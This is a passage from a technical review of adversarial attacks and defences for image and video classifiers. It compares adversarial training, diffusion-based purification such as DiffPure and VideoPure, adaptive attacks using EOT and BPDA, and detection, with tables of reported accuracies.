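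Aich and colleagues found an adversarially trained ResNet50 hard to fool, with GAMA doing only slightly better than the earlier generators. Adversarial training should work best against attacks like GAMA, whose output is bounded pixel noise like that used in the training. However, it lowers accuracy on clean images. In the GAMA tests, a normally trained ResNet50 classified 74.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports 64.0% for an adversarially trained ResNet50, and 37.9% under attack with a budget of 4.

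The inner maximum covers only changes within the budget. Moving an outline by two pixels can change some pixel values by 100, so training with a budget of 8 gives the classifier no examples of such a change. Nie and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results for both changes within a budget and shifts in position. The StAdv attack shifts pixels slightly instead of limiting how much their values change. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

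| Changes used in training | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ₂ attack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| ℓ₂ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Bounded by a perceptual distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |

Training against bounded pixel noise gave almost no protection against small shifts, and training against shifts gave none against noise. The last classifier was trained on changes limited by a distance between network features, similar to LPIPS. It resisted all three attacks moderately well, but scored about four points lower on clean images than the classifier trained against ℓ∞ noise. StAdv makes simpler changes than a diffusion model, so these results only suggest what would happen with latent edits.

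DiffAttack's own results are less clear. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, four adversarially trained classifiers kept a mean accuracy of 47.8% under DiffAttack and 48.5% under PI-FGSM. If adversarial training stopped only small pixel changes, DiffAttack should have had a larger lead. But three of the four classifiers share the surrogate's architecture, which makes transfer easier for both attacks.

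#### Training on generated images

A defender could also train on images that a generative attack produces. Chen and colleagues leave open whether training on DiffAttack's images would improve robustness, and whether it would raise or lower accuracy on clean photographs. Computing time is a serious obstacle, because at 29.9 seconds per image, attacking ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs once would take about 415 days on one graphics card. A trained perturbation generator, at 0.01 seconds per image, would take little more than three hours.

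Training on edited images can also teach the classifier mistakes if an edit turns the object into something else but the image keeps its old label. The StAdv row in the table suggests that a classifier trained only on latent edits might remain vulnerable to pixel noise.

Adding ordinary generated images, which are not themselves attacks, to the training data has already helped adversarial training. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, a 2021 method that does this had 65.2% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on clean images. The best of the other methods that used no extra real data had 61.7% and 87.3%. The generated data therefore seems to have added about 3.5 points to accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy, although the methods may differ in other ways. The attacks in this comparison were bounded pixel noise.

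### Adding noise and removing it again

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which uses a pretrained diffusion model for the purification described earlier and leaves the classifier unchanged. The defender chooses a time t* between 0 and 1, and a larger t* adds more noise to the image before the model denoises it.

On CIFAR-10 the defender sets t* to 0.1. With the standard noise schedule, this changes each pixel value by about 41 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a perturbation of 8 is hard to detect at any single pixel. The denoiser rebuilds the image using what it has learned about natural images, which rarely contain such patterns, so the perturbation should largely disappear.

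A coarser change is easier to detect through the noise. If an edit brightens a patch of 20 × 20 pixels by 8, averaging over the patch reduces the random noise from 41 to about 2, while the brightening remains close to 8. Natural images contain many smooth patches, so the denoiser is likely to keep this one. A latent edit such as DiffAttack's has already been through a diffusion model's denoising steps, so it is even more likely to resemble the images the purifier was trained on.

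Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. This also holds for latent edits, but the proof doesn't establish how much noise a defender needs. Enough noise to hide a changed outline may also hide the object's own outline. In their tests, the best noise level, t*, was 0.075 against ℓ∞ perturbations and 0.15 against StAdv, so the right setting depends on an attack that the defender may not know.

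#### Latent edits before and after purification

Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy NRP and DiffPure restored to an Inception-v3 classifier when the attack images were computed on that same model. The table converts their results to percentage error rates. These rates include mistakes the classifier makes without an attack. It misclassifies 19.5% of clean images before purification.

| Attack | Before purification | After NRP | After DiffPure |
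|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM (pixel-level) | 100.0 | 96.8 | 53.0 |
| MI-FGSM (pixel-level) | 100.0 | 94.1 | 61.6 |
| PI-FGSM (pixel-level) | 100.0 | 92.3 | 78.5 |
| NCF (recolouring) | 82.6 | 71.6 | 67.8 |
| DiffAttack (latent edit) | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.2 |

DiffPure lowered the error rate caused by DiffAttack by only 13.9 percentage points, compared with 47.0 for S²I-FGSM. Chen and colleagues take the small drop as evidence that DiffAttack is robust to purification. But PI-FGSM still caused more errors than DiffAttack after purification, because it had caused more before it. PI-FGSM spreads its changes over patches of neighbouring pixels, so a coarse perturbation may survive purification even if no generative model produced it.

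Recolouring survived well too. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related changes.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

None of the attacks in that table accounted for the purifier. Real attackers may learn which defence a system uses, and a defence that works only while it stays secret can then fail suddenly. Jiang and colleagues tested Temporal Shuffle, a video defence that randomly reorders frames. A recogniser with this defence kept 84.1% accuracy under PGD, but only 12.9% when the attack accounted for the shuffling.

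An informed attack, usually called an adaptive attack, treats the purifier P and the classifier f as a single network, f(P(x)), and optimises the image x against both. This is difficult with diffusion purifiers because they add fresh random noise on every run, which changes the gradient, and because backpropagation through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory.

The attacker can deal with the randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, often 20, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). BPDA saves memory by leaving the purifier out of the backward pass, like the Diff-PGD shortcut described earlier. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this approximation works fairly well for blurring and JPEG, which change an image little, but much less well for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. More exact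 methods recompute the intermediate results instead of storing them all.

#### How the estimates for DiffPure fell

The choice of attack made a large difference even in DiffPure's original tests. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the defended classifier kept 81.4% accuracy under BPDA with EOT but 70.6% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, which Nie and colleagues ran with gradients computed through the whole purifier. They compared the 70.6% with the 65.2% of the best adversarially trained classifier that used no extra data, and concluded that purification was the stronger defence. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4, DiffPure kept 40.9% accuracy, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training.

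In an ablation, Nie and colleagues tested a version that denoised without randomness. It was slightly more accurate on clean images, at 90.8% compared with 89.0% for the randomised version, but its accuracy fell to 39.9% under attack. They argue that randomness makes the classifier more robust. But randomness also makes the gradient harder to estimate, so the randomised version's higher accuracy under attack could partly reflect a weaker attack.

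Later studies support the second explanation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one re-evaluation that found the gains from diffusion models had been overestimated, and another that measured robust accuracy at 45.83%. If that figure is for the same CIFAR-10 test, DiffPure's robust accuracy is about a third lower than first claimed and well below that of adversarial training. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers because it could not use their gradients effectively. One of them found that PGD with EOT was a stronger test.

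*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a still lower worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps. The test used 100 steps of PGD with EOT, a budget of 8, and 64 images that the purifier had first classified correctly. The purifier sometimes misclassifies such images by chance, and repeated trials make it more likely that this will happen at least once. An image with a 5% chance of error on each run will almost certainly be misclassified at least once in 100 runs. Some of the apparent vulnerability may therefore come from chance errors rather than the attack.

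The experiment took two days on two high-end graphics cards, which helps explain why most evaluations are small. *NADD* (2026) tested its purifier with PGD and EOT on 512 images, the same number Nie and colleagues used.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers rarely restored the original image. More often, they smoothed the perturbation into a weaker change with a consistent direction, which an informed attacker may be able to exploit.

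Most of these evaluations test bounded pixel noise, so they do not measure how well purification would stop latent edits by an attacker who knows about the defence. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) also tests its purifier on CIFAR-10 against AdvDiff, which generates misleading images from scratch.

### VideoPure and the purification of clips

Purifying a clip one frame at a time can damage it badly. When Jiang and colleagues applied DiffPure with Stable Diffusion to separate frames, the recogniser's accuracy on clean clips fell to 49.5%. With a diffusion model trained on video it was 94.1%. Their own defence, VideoPure, uses the same video model in three stages:

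1. DDIM inversion takes the clip back 6 of the sampler's 50 steps, to a slightly noisy latent. At each step, every frame receives the noise estimated for the first frame. This mismatch prevents the later denoising from restoring the perturbation in detail.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise and predicts the finished clip at each step. An optimiser pushes each prediction away from the input, while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the estimated motion.
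3. The recogniser classifies the six intermediate predictions and the final clip, and the most common label wins.

The first stage matters most against an uninformed attacker. Under PGD, a Non-local recogniser had 36.6% accuracy on UCF-101 with ordinary DDIM inversion and 94.1% with the first frame's noise shared.

Jiang and colleagues used six attacks, two uninformed and four informed, with a budget of 4. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean clips, mean accuracy over the six attacks, and the lowest accuracy under any one attack. In this comparison, DiffPure uses the same video diffusion model.

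| Recogniser and clips | VideoPure, clean | VideoPure, mean | VideoPure, lowest | DiffPure, mean | DiffPure, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 96 | 85.9 | 55.4 | 66.7 | 39.6 |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 98 | 78.9 | 63.4 | 75.3 | 52.5 |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 91 | 83.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 54.0 |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 93 | 80.8 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |

The lowest figures are a better guide than the means, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The lowest figures average 61.5% for VideoPure and 47.5% for DiffPure. VideoPure still leads, but its accuracy is far below the 82.3% average that Jiang and colleagues report.

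Some of the informed attacks clearly failed. With the Non-local recogniser on UCF-101, accuracy was 94.1% under ordinary PGD but 100% under PGD with BPDA, which was higher than on clean clips. Knowing the defence cannot put an attacker at a disadvantage, because an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack instead. The BPDA gradient was probably misleading. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* would predict this for a diffusion purifier. An attack that computed the gradient through the purifier in segments left accuracy 11 to 27 points lower than PGD with BPDA did in all four tests.

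VideoPure's design also makes it hard to test. Jiang and colleagues intended the optimisation and the voting to make attacks settle on poor solutions, so a low success rate may mean only that the attack got stuck. Under AutoAttack, VideoPure's accuracy was 73.3% and DiffPure's was 26.7%, but the test used only 30 clips because one of AutoAttack's component attacks took 10.3 hours per clip. A stronger attack could still lower these figures, as happened with DiffPure on images.

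VideoPure improves only slightly on DiffPure against transfer attacks. The researchers computed perturbations on one video recogniser with a budget of 16 and used them against the other. Mean accuracy was 32.3% without a defence, 48.7% with DiffPure and 50.8% with VideoPure. However, VideoPure is faster, taking 8.5 seconds per clip compared with 37.8 for DiffPure. The tests do not include attacks computed on image models, such as I2V, or edits made through a diffusion model, such as ReToMe-VA.

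### Detecting an attacked image

A detector tries to reject an attacked image instead of classifying it correctly. The main evidence on how generative attacks fare against detectors comes from GAMA's context-consistency check, which looks for implausible pairs of labels and doesn't examine the image. Neither GAMA's defence tests nor DiffAttack's main ones include a detector that looks for traces of generation or editing.

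Such a detector would probably work better against some of these attacks than others. Encoding and decoding a photograph with Stable Diffusion changes it measurably even without an attack, so a latent edit may leave recognisable traces. Harmless edits made with the same software would leave similar traces, so the detector would have to tell the two apart. GAMA does not use an image generator, so a detector trained to recognise generated pictures might miss its noise.
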